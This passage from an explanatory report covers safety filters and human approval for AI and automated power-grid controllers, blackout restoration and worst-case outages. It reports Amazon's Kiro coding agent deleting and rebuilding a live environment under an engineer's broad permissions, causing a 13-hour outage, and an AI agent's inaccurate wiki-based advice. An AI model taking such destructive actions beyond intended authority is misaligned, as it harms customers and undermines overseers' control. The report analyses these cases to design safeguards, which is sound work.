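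In 2025, a command to open a breaker blacked out part of Wyoming. No interlock would have blocked it, because the breaker was in good order and was built to open under load. The danger was the effect on voltage across the region, which no contact on a breaker can measure.

### Programs that check each command

A checking program sits between the controller and the equipment and applies one rule:

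command u passes only if f(x, u) is in S

Here x is the current state of the grid, and f is a model that predicts the next state if the command goes ahead. S, the safe set, contains every state in which all limits hold. If the predicted state falls outside S, the program blocks the command and usually substitutes a safe one.

Suppose a line can carry 100 MW and now carries 92. A controller orders a change that would add 12 MW. The program predicts 104 MW, blocks the change, and may allow an increase of 8 MW instead. This check doesn't depend on how the controller chose its command, so it works as easily for a neural network as for a fixed rule.

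Checking only the next state can miss an overload that is already unavoidable. Suppose the line carries 96 MW, demand is adding 5 MW a minute, and the controller can remove at most 2 MW a minute. If it removes all it can, the line will carry 99 MW after one minute, which passes the check. After two minutes it will carry 102 MW, and no available command can prevent that. The safe set should therefore include only states from which the available commands can keep the grid within its limits.

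Engineers can also make a controller slow down as it nears a limit. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, do this with a control barrier function, a formula that measures the remaining margin. For voltage they use

h = (v − 0.95) × (1.05 − v)

where v is the voltage as a fraction of its normal value. The margin h is 0.0025 at normal voltage, 0.0009 at 1.04, zero at 1.05 and negative beyond that. In its simplest form, the rule is

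rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. When h is large, it may fall quickly. When h is close to zero it may barely fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. If a command would break the rule, the program replaces it with the closest one that doesn't.

This method is appealing because engineers can sometimes prove that it works, whereas simulation covers only the conditions that somebody thought to try. If the model is accurate and the equipment can carry out the substituted commands, a grid that starts in the safe set stays there.

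### Tests on simulated grids

Malik tested a checking program, or shield, on learned controllers. It simulated one step ahead and refused any action that would overload a line. These were the average results on a small grid after Malik forced a line out of service:

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% of the limit | 0 |
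| Learned controller with the shield | 158 | 114% of the limit | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned controller with the shield | 200 | 85% of the limit | 0.25 |

The shield tripled survival, but it did not enforce the limit it was meant to enforce. The likely reason is that the outage had already overloaded the grid and no permitted action could relieve it in one step. According to the paper's appendix, the controllers could only disconnect a line or do nothing, and the shield's substitute for a refused action was to do nothing. (The main text describes a search for the nearest safe action instead.)

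The best result came from a better controller, which proposed an unsafe action about once in four runs. In normal conditions, runs using random actions filtered by the shield lasted 102 steps on average, compared with 164 for a learned controller with no shield. A veto can only remove some bad actions, so the controller still has to propose good ones. On a much larger grid, every version lasted all 200 steps, so the shield made no difference to survival. These figures should be treated with caution because they all come from an unfinished draft.

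Albustami and colleagues tested their filter on two standard model grids with conventional controllers. When demand rose by 5% in a fifth of a second, the voltage came within about 0.7 percentage points of a limit without the filter and 2.2 with it. In harder tests, the filter eliminated one violation and reduced another by a factor of about 5.6. When the equipment isn't strong enough to satisfy every limit, the filter can only select the least harmful command.

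The proof also covered only a 2% rise in demand, while the simulations went up to 20%. The researchers left out two generators whose voltage was outside the limits from the start, since a guarantee of staying in the safe set cannot apply to equipment that is already outside it. Their mathematics allows for a learned controller, but they did not test one.

A filter that depends on data from the whole grid stops working when communications fail. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) avoids this problem with filters that use only the local frequency and its rate of change. On a simulated 39-bus grid, these filters kept the frequency within limits unless they reacted too slowly or the inverter (the electronics that connect a battery or solar plant to the grid) had no spare power.

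### How many wrong commands get through

The value of a check depends on how often it misses. If a share w of commands is wrong and the check misses a share m of those, then

share of commands that are wrong and get through = w × m

Suppose one command in 1,000 is wrong and an independent check misses 1% of wrong commands. Then one command in 100,000 is wrong and gets through. Suppose instead that the controller and the check read the same faulty sensor, so the check misses half of the wrong commands. Then one in 2,000 gets through, 50 times as many. A controller that issues a command every five minutes issues about 105,000 a year, so about one wrong command a year would get through in the first case and about one a week in the second.

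A second check would help very little if it used the same sensor, but much more if it had its own, even if the program reading that sensor were crude. When the controller kept raising the voltage because its sensor had frozen at 96%, even the simplest check with its own voltmeter would have caught the error.

A check can also refuse good commands. If it wrongly refuses 1% of them, then out of 1,000 commands it will refuse about 10 good ones and one bad one, so about ten of every eleven vetoes will be false alarms. Staff who see this every day may start to override the check or switch it off. The regional coordinator in Wyoming's blackout ignored a correct warning after about 64 false ones. An operator choosing a checking program should therefore ask how often it refuses good commands as well as how often it misses bad ones, because a program could avoid missing any bad commands by refusing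 everything.

### Checks that each see only one site

Suppose 50 battery sites feed a line that has 1,000 MW to spare, and each site may shift its output by 30 MW. A program at each site compares 30 MW with 1,000 MW and approves the shift. If all 50 act at once, they put

50 × 30 = 1,500 MW

on the line and overload it by 500 MW. Every check gave the right answer for its own site. Better local programs wouldn't fix this, because none of them has the number that matters.

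The operator could give each of the 50 sites a fixed 20 MW share of the 1,000 MW of spare capacity. That is safe even if communications fail, but it wastes capacity when only a few sites use their shares. A central program could instead keep a running total and approve requests until the capacity runs out. It would approve 33 sites, for a total of 990 MW, and refuse the 34th. The sites could fall back to 20 MW each whenever they lost contact with the program, provided that it first cancelled or counted any larger shifts it had already approved.

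*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) suggests a central filter for the program that adjusts generators across a grid. In its simplified model, a line's new flow is the present flow plus a weighted sum of the ordered changes, so the filter can calculate the changes' combined effect before sending them. The filter is a research direction and is not in use.

Local refusals can also add up to a large shortfall. Suppose the grid is short of power and the operator orders all 50 sites to supply 30 MW more. If each local program refuses because the voltage at its site is slightly outside the limits, the grid goes without 1,500 MW. The Spanish plants that disconnected together in 2025 were protecting themselves in much the same way. Before installing a veto at many sites, engineers should simulate what happens if all of them use it at once.

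### Simulating the command first

A full simulation can catch effects that a local program misses. It applies the command to a model of the grid, calculates every flow and voltage, and tests N-1 security. The command goes to the real equipment only if the results stay within limits.

A rule requiring a simulation before each command would probably have stopped the German operators from joining the two busbars in 2006. But the Wyoming operators did run a simulation, and the harmful command passed because the simulation's model of the generators was wrong.

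This kind of check is more useful when an AI system proposes the commands, provided that it writes them in a form software can read. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a language model to recommend which lines to open when a utility cuts power to reduce the risk of wildfire. The model produces a structured list, which a separate program can verify before anyone acts on it. The model may open only a limited number of lines and may not close any. These restrictions rule out many errors before any checking begins. But the model learned from a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage, and a check based on the same calculation would leave it out too.

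*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that looks for the cause of an overload or a bad voltage, changes a generator's output or switches a line, recalculates the flows, and tries again, up to 50 times. It checks each change only after making it, which is harmless in the simulator where it ran. On a live grid, every failed attempt would be a real disturbance, so the agent would need a copy of the grid to experiment on and no connection to the equipment.

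An approval can also become outdated while a command waits in a queue, as happened in October 2025 when Amazon's program applied a plan too late. Each approval should therefore record the conditions it depends on and expire when they no longer hold.

### Human approval and automation bias

Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before the system takes it, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can interrupt. They would let automation make millisecond decisions within preset limits, put people on the loop for steady operation, and require human approval for decisions with serious consequences. In a major crisis, people would set the goals and limits themselves. This division is sensible, although they support it with argument rather than a trial.

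Human approval works only if the person has time to understand the command and would notice if it was wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too readily, either by following its wrong advice or by overlooking a problem it didn't flag.

The clearest evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flying task. When an automated aid failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded to it about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

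Grid operators train for years and know their equipment, so results from students in a simulator may not apply to them. There is little public evidence on how often operators accept wrong AI advice in an emergency. Thapa and colleagues describe an operator who accepts an unsafe recommendation under time pressure, but the example is hypothetical. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that stress and too much information narrow people's attention and increase their errors, which suggests that reviewers would be least reliable when a mistake would do the most harm.

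Control room staff in Ohio wrongly trusted silent alarms, while staff in Wyoming doubted a correct warning. Both groups relied on how their system had behaved before, which is reasonable but fails when the system does something new.

In a more recent case, Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's shopping business had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked customers out of checkout. It links one outage to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. Amazon replied, in a later Fortune article (2026), that only one incident involved AI and that its systems had let a user's error spread too far. Fortune also cites reports that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor before someone deleted the reference. Even by Amazon's account, bad advice can do as much damage as a bad command if a person acts on it.

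Volume makes careful review harder. Staff at the California ISO used to spend nearly five minutes on each maintenance request, but now review the AI tool's recommendations on more than 500 requests a night. If one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, reviewers would see a wrong one about every second night. The tool saves time only if they spend much less than five minutes on each request, but reviewing that quickly also makes errors easy to miss.

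Utilities could measure this directly. Airports regularly insert false images of weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff review, which shows how many the staff catch. A utility could plant wrong recommendations in the same way and count how many its reviewers approve, with a separate safeguard to keep those recommendations from reaching equipment. This would give it a measured value of m for human review, which most utilities now only assume.

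### The Kiro interruption at Amazon

In the December 2025 failure at Amazon Web Services, an approval step existed but did not apply. The fullest account is Rosner-Uddin's (2026) Financial Times article, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let the coding bot, Kiro, make changes to a live system, and its decision to delete and rebuild the environment interrupted the service for 13 hours.

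Normally a second person must approve such changes. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions, and that nobody required a second approval. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervening, and called the result "entirely foreseeable". The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

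Amazon rejects much of this. It blames a misconfigured role that gave the engineer overly broad permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or with manual work. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that users configure which actions it may take.

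The two accounts disagree more about blame than about how the failure happened. In both, an engineer had permission to make a drastic change alone, and the agent acted with that permission. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake. But the engineer was probably given that permission on the assumption that an experienced person would hesitate before deleting a live system, and giving an agent the same permission does not make it hesitate. An agent can also use a forgotten permission within seconds of finding it.

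Actions such as deleting a live system or opening a major power line should need a second approval, no matter which person or program requests them. The agent should have its own identity with fewer permissions than its user, and neither should be able to waive the second approval. A confirmation prompt that the user can turn off therefore shouldn't count as a safeguard.

Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer under its new review rule, as The Stack points out, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Whether the rule would have prevented the December failure depends on those details. A similar failure could happen again if one AI agent can approve another's change, or if a person approves the agent's access once rather than approving each deletion.

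### What official guidance asks for

Much of the guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 concerns vetoes and fallbacks. It warns that AI can increase the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly. It also states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

For AI in general, the agencies ask operators to:

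- limit active control of equipment by AI without a human in the loop
- set safe operating bounds, and fall back to ordinary automation or manual control when the AI performs badly
- log the AI's decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines
- test the AI away from live equipment before using it there
- train staff to check its output against other sensors, and to keep the skills they need to work without it.

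Giving the agent a separate identity would make a case like Kiro's easier to investigate, because investigators could tell from the log whether the engineer or the agent had acted. It would prevent such a case only if the agent's permissions were also separate. The call for a human in the loop is harder to apply, because the agencies note that problems with active AI can escalate before operators become aware of them. For such problems, a fixed limit on the equipment protects better than requiring human approval.

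The guidance is voluntary, but Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the EU's AI Act requires people to be able to oversee high-risk systems, including safety components in electricity, gas, water and road traffic. Where appropriate, the systems must also have built-in constraints that they themselves cannot override. The Act doesn't specify the constraints for a given substation or pump. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from the international standards bodies, is closer to engineering practice and discusses surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that don't use AI.

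*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out a plan by NIST, the US standards agency, for a more specific guide to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. ANSI (2026) lists examples the guide may cover, including robots with fail-safe controllers that follow fixed rules, and AI that reduces its own role under bad conditions while alerting a supervisor.

Guidance also has to cover tools that change after approval. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, a consultancy's reading of federal security audits from 2026, reports that FERC staff found AI tools with capabilities that existing reviews had not assessed. For instance, a utility might approve an assistant that can only read data and later install an update that lets it send commands. Unless the update triggers a new review, the assistant would gain authority over equipment without anyone having decided to give it.

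## Restoration and the worst plausible outcomes

When every safeguard has failed and a grid has shut down completely, the harm depends largely on how soon engineers can restart it. Most power stations need electricity to run their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, so engineers can't simply switch them back on.

### Restarting a dead grid

Engineers call a restart without outside power a black start. It usually goes like this:

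1. A plant that can start by itself does so. Hydroelectric plants suit this job because they need little more than a battery and an open water gate. Some gas plants have a diesel generator to start them.
2. The plant energises a few nearby lines and customers, which form a small island.
3. Operators use the island's power to start larger stations, and reconnect customers in blocks as output grows.
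4. Once two islands are stable, operators match their voltage, frequency and phase and join them.

Reconnecting customers can quickly lower the frequency in a small electrical island. If the island's generators are rated at 500 MVA with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, reconnecting customers who normally draw 20 MW makes the frequency initially fall at 0.25 hertz per second. But after several hours without power, fridges, heaters and pumps all start together, and the same customers may briefly draw 60 MW. The frequency then initially falls at 0.75 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would drop from 50 to 49 hertz in 1.3 seconds, which could trigger load shedding.

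Operators therefore keep the blocks small, and a common rule of thumb limits each one to about 5% of the generation already running. If they add a block that size every ten minutes and new generation keeps pace, the island doubles in size in about 2 hours 20 minutes. At that rate, growing from 100 MW to Spain's 25,000 MW would take about 19 hours.

Spain took about that long in 2025, even with several islands growing at once and help from France and Morocco. Red Eléctrica energised its first substation at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, over a line from France (Red Eléctrica, 2025). The Spanish government's inquiry, La Moncloa's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, reports that the first customers, drawing 31 MW, got power back at 13:07, and that the three main islands grew from the French border in Catalonia and the Basque Country and from the Moroccan link in the south.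 Hydroelectric plants started other islands, and operators joined the main ones between 17:49 and 19:53.

Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* that Spain's gas plants raised their output from about 5,000 MW before the blackout to 12,000 MW during the recovery. France supplied up to 2,000 MW and Morocco 900 MW. Portugal started a hydroelectric plant and a 990 MW gas plant that it keeps purely as a reserve, and later also drew power from Spain. The four Spanish nuclear plants that had been running shut down safely and took no part in the recovery. Emergency generators ran their cooling until outside power returned.

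Operators had restored about half of Spain's demand by 00:06, when they turned back on the central program that adjusts generators. This suggests it would be useful to require that people be able to restart the grid with AI controllers switched off, although that is an inference from conventional automation.

### How long restoration takes

The usual restoration times given for the Iberian blackout are 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, which Digital Substation takes from the final European report. These figures appear to describe the transmission grids. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that the grids were fully restored at 00:22 in Portugal and 04:00 in Spain. Spanish customers waited longer, with 99.95% of demand restored by 07:00, about 18 and a half hours after the blackout began.

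| Blackout | Time to restore power |
|---|---|
| Czech Republic, 2025 | Under 6 hours |
| Wyoming, 2025 | Up to 9.5 hours |
| Chile, 2025 | About 9 hours for 90% of household consumption |
| Portugal, 2025 | About 12 hours for the transmission grid |
| Italy, 2003 | About 18 hours |
| Spain, 2025 | About 16 hours for the transmission grid, 18.5 for nearly all demand |
| United States, 2003 | Up to 4 days in some areas, according to the final official report |

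Britain plans for a slower recovery. The *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a draft by the grid operator NESO, describes a legal requirement to be able to restore 60% of demand in each of seven regions within 24 hours, and all of it within five days. This capability must be in place by 31 December 2026. These are minimum standards, so an actual recovery could be quicker. But Britain can count on less outside help than Spain could, because it has no alternating-current connection to continental Europe.

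### Damaged equipment

The grids in the table recovered within days largely because most of their equipment still worked, since relays had disconnected it before it could burn out. The relays that help spread a cascade therefore also speed recovery, which is a good reason not to try to prevent cascades by making relays much slower to trip.

Large transformers would be the hardest equipment to replace. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers often build them to order, and by the mid-2020s buyers commonly waited two to four years for one. Utilities keep some spares and can route power around a single failed transformer, but they could not easily replace dozens at once.

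A brief overload seldom destroys a transformer. A standard engineering formula for ordinary paper insulation is

rate of ageing = 2^((θ − 98) / 6)

where θ is the temperature of the hottest part of the winding in degrees Celsius, and a rate of 1 is normal. At 128°C the insulation ages 32 times as fast, so one day uses up about a month of its life. Above about 140°C, gas bubbles can form and the insulation may fail suddenly. An AI controller would therefore have to sustain a severe overload, and the relays and operators would have to miss it. An AI system that also wrote the relay settings could make both errors. This is an inference, and there is no public case of an AI controller destroying a large transformer.

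Damaged equipment can prolong an outage for weeks, even when no AI is involved. In early 1998 the four main cables supplying central Auckland, New Zealand, failed within weeks of one another, and the business district went without a normal supply for about five weeks.

### Exhausted backup and failed restarts

Restoration also depends on batteries and fuel. Substations use batteries to operate their circuit breakers, and control rooms need working links to the substations. If the batteries run down, crews have to visit the substations, possibly without phones. NESO warns that mobile phones and landlines may work only briefly after a national blackout. Owners of 83% of the generating capacity contracted for a British restart have confirmed that it will have 72 hours of resilience by the deadline. Full restoration can legally take up to 120 hours, so a slow restart could outlast even those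 reserves unless fuel deliveries continued.

La Moncloa reports that several Spanish distribution companies could not operate some substations remotely even after power had returned to them, so they had to send staff. Telecoms problems also delayed contact between control centres and crews.

A blackout in Chile on 25 February 2025 cut power to the building that housed the main control centre of Transelec, the country's largest transmission company. The head of the national grid coordinator confirmed that failures in remote controls and computer systems had delayed restoration, according to Primicias' *Estas fueron las causas del apagón masivo en Chile*. Even so, 90% of household consumption was back by midnight, according to Hoy Día. La Tercera's *Apagón 25F* reports that an auditor hired by the coordinator later found that required tests would have revealed weaknesses in the power supply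 to Transelec's building.

A restart can also fail. Spain's southern electrical island lost its connection to Morocco at 14:34, an hour and a half after it first received power, and operators had to restart it. Several Spanish plants required to start without outside power could not do so reliably, and joined only when power arrived from elsewhere. The European panel recommends black-start tests every three years and after major changes to voltage controls or protection.

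Cuba's grid is much weaker than Spain's. In October 2024 it collapsed several times within days as engineers tried to restore it. After a later national blackout, Monitoreamos reported that about half the country still had no power 48 hours later, even though engineers had reconnected most of the grid. The outage continued because the power stations could produce only about half the electricity the island needed.

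### A controller that repeats its error

An AI controller that helped cause a blackout could cause another during the restart. The fault may still be in its software, and the small islands of a recovering grid can absorb less error than the full grid could. If each attempt takes T hours and has a chance q of ending in another collapse, the average time to a successful restart is

T / (1 − q)

If each attempt takes 10 hours and fails with probability q, restoration takes an average of 20 hours at q = 0.5 and 100 hours at q = 0.9. By then, many of the backup supplies would have run out. The formula assumes that q stays the same, but a controller that repeated the same mistake every time would keep q close to 1 until somebody disconnected it.

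Engineers would probably disconnect a controller after one or two failures if they suspected it was the cause. In October 2025, Amazon staff restored healthy capacity partly by turning off an automatic response that kept removing it. A grid operator might find it harder to disconnect a controller that belonged to another company and ran on thousands of home batteries, which would switch back on by themselves as each district regained power. The batteries could be set to resume automatic control only after receiving a signal from the grid operator.

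### Deaths in long outages

Official counts usually include only deaths that someone has linked to the outage. Researchers get a fuller estimate by comparing all deaths with the number normally expected. In 2012, Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell did this for the 2003 blackout in New York City and estimated about 90 extra deaths, a rise of 28%. For the Texas cold of 2021, BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 extra deaths, with a plausible range of roughly 430 to 980, compared with an official count of at least 210. The BuzzFeed News estimate includes deaths from the cold itself.

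The best evidence on a very long outage comes from Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria wrecked the grid in September 2017 and full restoration took about 11 months. Nishant Kishore and colleagues surveyed households in 2018 and found that they had gone an average of 84 days without electricity. The team estimated 4,645 extra deaths by the end of 2017, with a range of about 800 to 8,500. A separate study by George Washington University, which used death records up to February 2018, estimated 2,975.

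About a third of the deaths in the household survey followed delayed or interrupted medical care, which a power cut can cause. But the hurricane also destroyed roads and homes, so neither estimate measures the effect of the outage alone. By the university's estimate, about one person in 1,100 died. Puerto Rico received fuel, generators and repair crews from outside, and a country whose neighbours were also without power could not rely on such help.

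### Gartner's forecast for 2028

Gartner (2026), a business consultancy, predicted in February that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Gartner argues that AI models are so opaque that even their developers can't always predict what a small configuration change will do. Its example is a model that mistakes demand for instability and cuts off whole regions unnecessarily. The announcement includes no data, method or probability to support the prediction.

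The mechanism is plausible, since shared software has failed on a huge scale before. But the example starts from the claim that modern power networks rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time. In their public statements, PJM, ERCOT and California's grid operator describe using AI for forecasting and advice, while conventional programs do the balancing. The prediction is also hard to score, because the announcement doesn't define what counts as a shutdown. A national blackout would qualify, but it's unclear whether closing one water plant for a day would.

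The absence of a confirmed case doesn't refute the forecast. Even if the chance of such a shutdown were 45% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of going five years without one. AI has also had little authority over grids for most of the past five years, so that record is even weaker evidence about a future in which it has more.

Gartner recommends an override that lets authorised staff switch off the AI, and a detailed simulation for testing changes before they are made. Both are sensible but limited. Switching off a controller stops its wrong commands but also leaves the equipment uncontrolled, so the override is only as safe as the state the equipment defaults to. Staff also could not use it in time to stop a cascade that takes seconds.

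### Could a cascade become a global catastrophe?

The strongest case for a blackout across continents involves a faulty update to a widely used AI controller. North America and Europe have separate grids, so an overload in one can't spread to the other, but the update could reach both on the same day, as CrowdStrike's update reached computers around the world. If both grids failed, each country would have to restart without help from its neighbours, which Spain received within the first ten minutes of its blackout. If the fault also damaged transformers, the factories that make replacements might be without power too.

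Food would then become the main concern. In 2024, Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues modelled a worldwide loss of electricity and industry. They estimated crop yields would fall by 15 to 37% in the first year, and by 35 to 48% once stocks of fertiliser, fuel and pesticides ran out. Such losses, with little transport to move food, could kill very large numbers of people. A war or pandemic at the same time would make recovery harder. The study assumes the infrastructure has already failed, so it doesn't estimate how likely that is.

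One estimate is much higher. In 2008 William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic attack, told Congress that a death toll of 90% of Americans after a long loss of infrastructure was in the correct range. He based this on how many people a rural economy could support without modern infrastructure, and acknowledged that no country that size had experienced such a loss. In Puerto Rico, which received outside aid, about 0.1% of the population died. There are no data to show where between those figures the death toll would fall in a large country without aid.

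The catastrophic case is weakest in assuming that the outage would last for months. The error would have to destroy equipment in many countries or block repeated restart attempts, while staff failed to disconnect the controllers. Both are less likely because companies use different controllers and many grid operators give AI little authority. These obstacles would shrink if the industry settled on a few models and operators lost the skill to work without them.

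Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain why a global disaster might not be existential. They count three outcomes as existential: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Because people live in many places and circumstances, an argument for extinction must show why survival, adaptation and recovery would all fail, not just that disruption would be severe. People could permanently lose influence without a disaster, by gradually handing over authority until they had no realistic way to take it back.

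They seem right that blackout records can show how a failure spreads, but not whether humanity could recover from a worldwide failure.

### Which probabilities rest on data

| Claim | Basis for a probability |
|---|---|
| A grid will have a large blackout in a given year | Decades of records, though few very large events |
| An undamaged grid will recover within a few days | A small number of national blackouts |
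| A long outage will cause a given number of deaths | Mortality studies, with wide ranges |
| AI will shut down national infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028 | Gartner's judgement, with no stated probability |
| One AI error will black out several separate grids | No known case and no tested model |
| A cascade will lead to an existential outcome | None |

Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction, and one would mean little because it would depend on guesses about each step in their argument. Their illustrative path has six steps, from a hazardous use of AI through large-scale spread and failed intervention to an existential outcome. If each step had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the whole path would have a chance of about 1.6%. At 10% per step, it would be one in a million. Both percentages are invented, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

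Data on the early steps would be easier to collect. Regulators could require companies to report wrong commands from AI controllers, including those a safeguard stopped, and grid operators could publish how often black-start tests fail.
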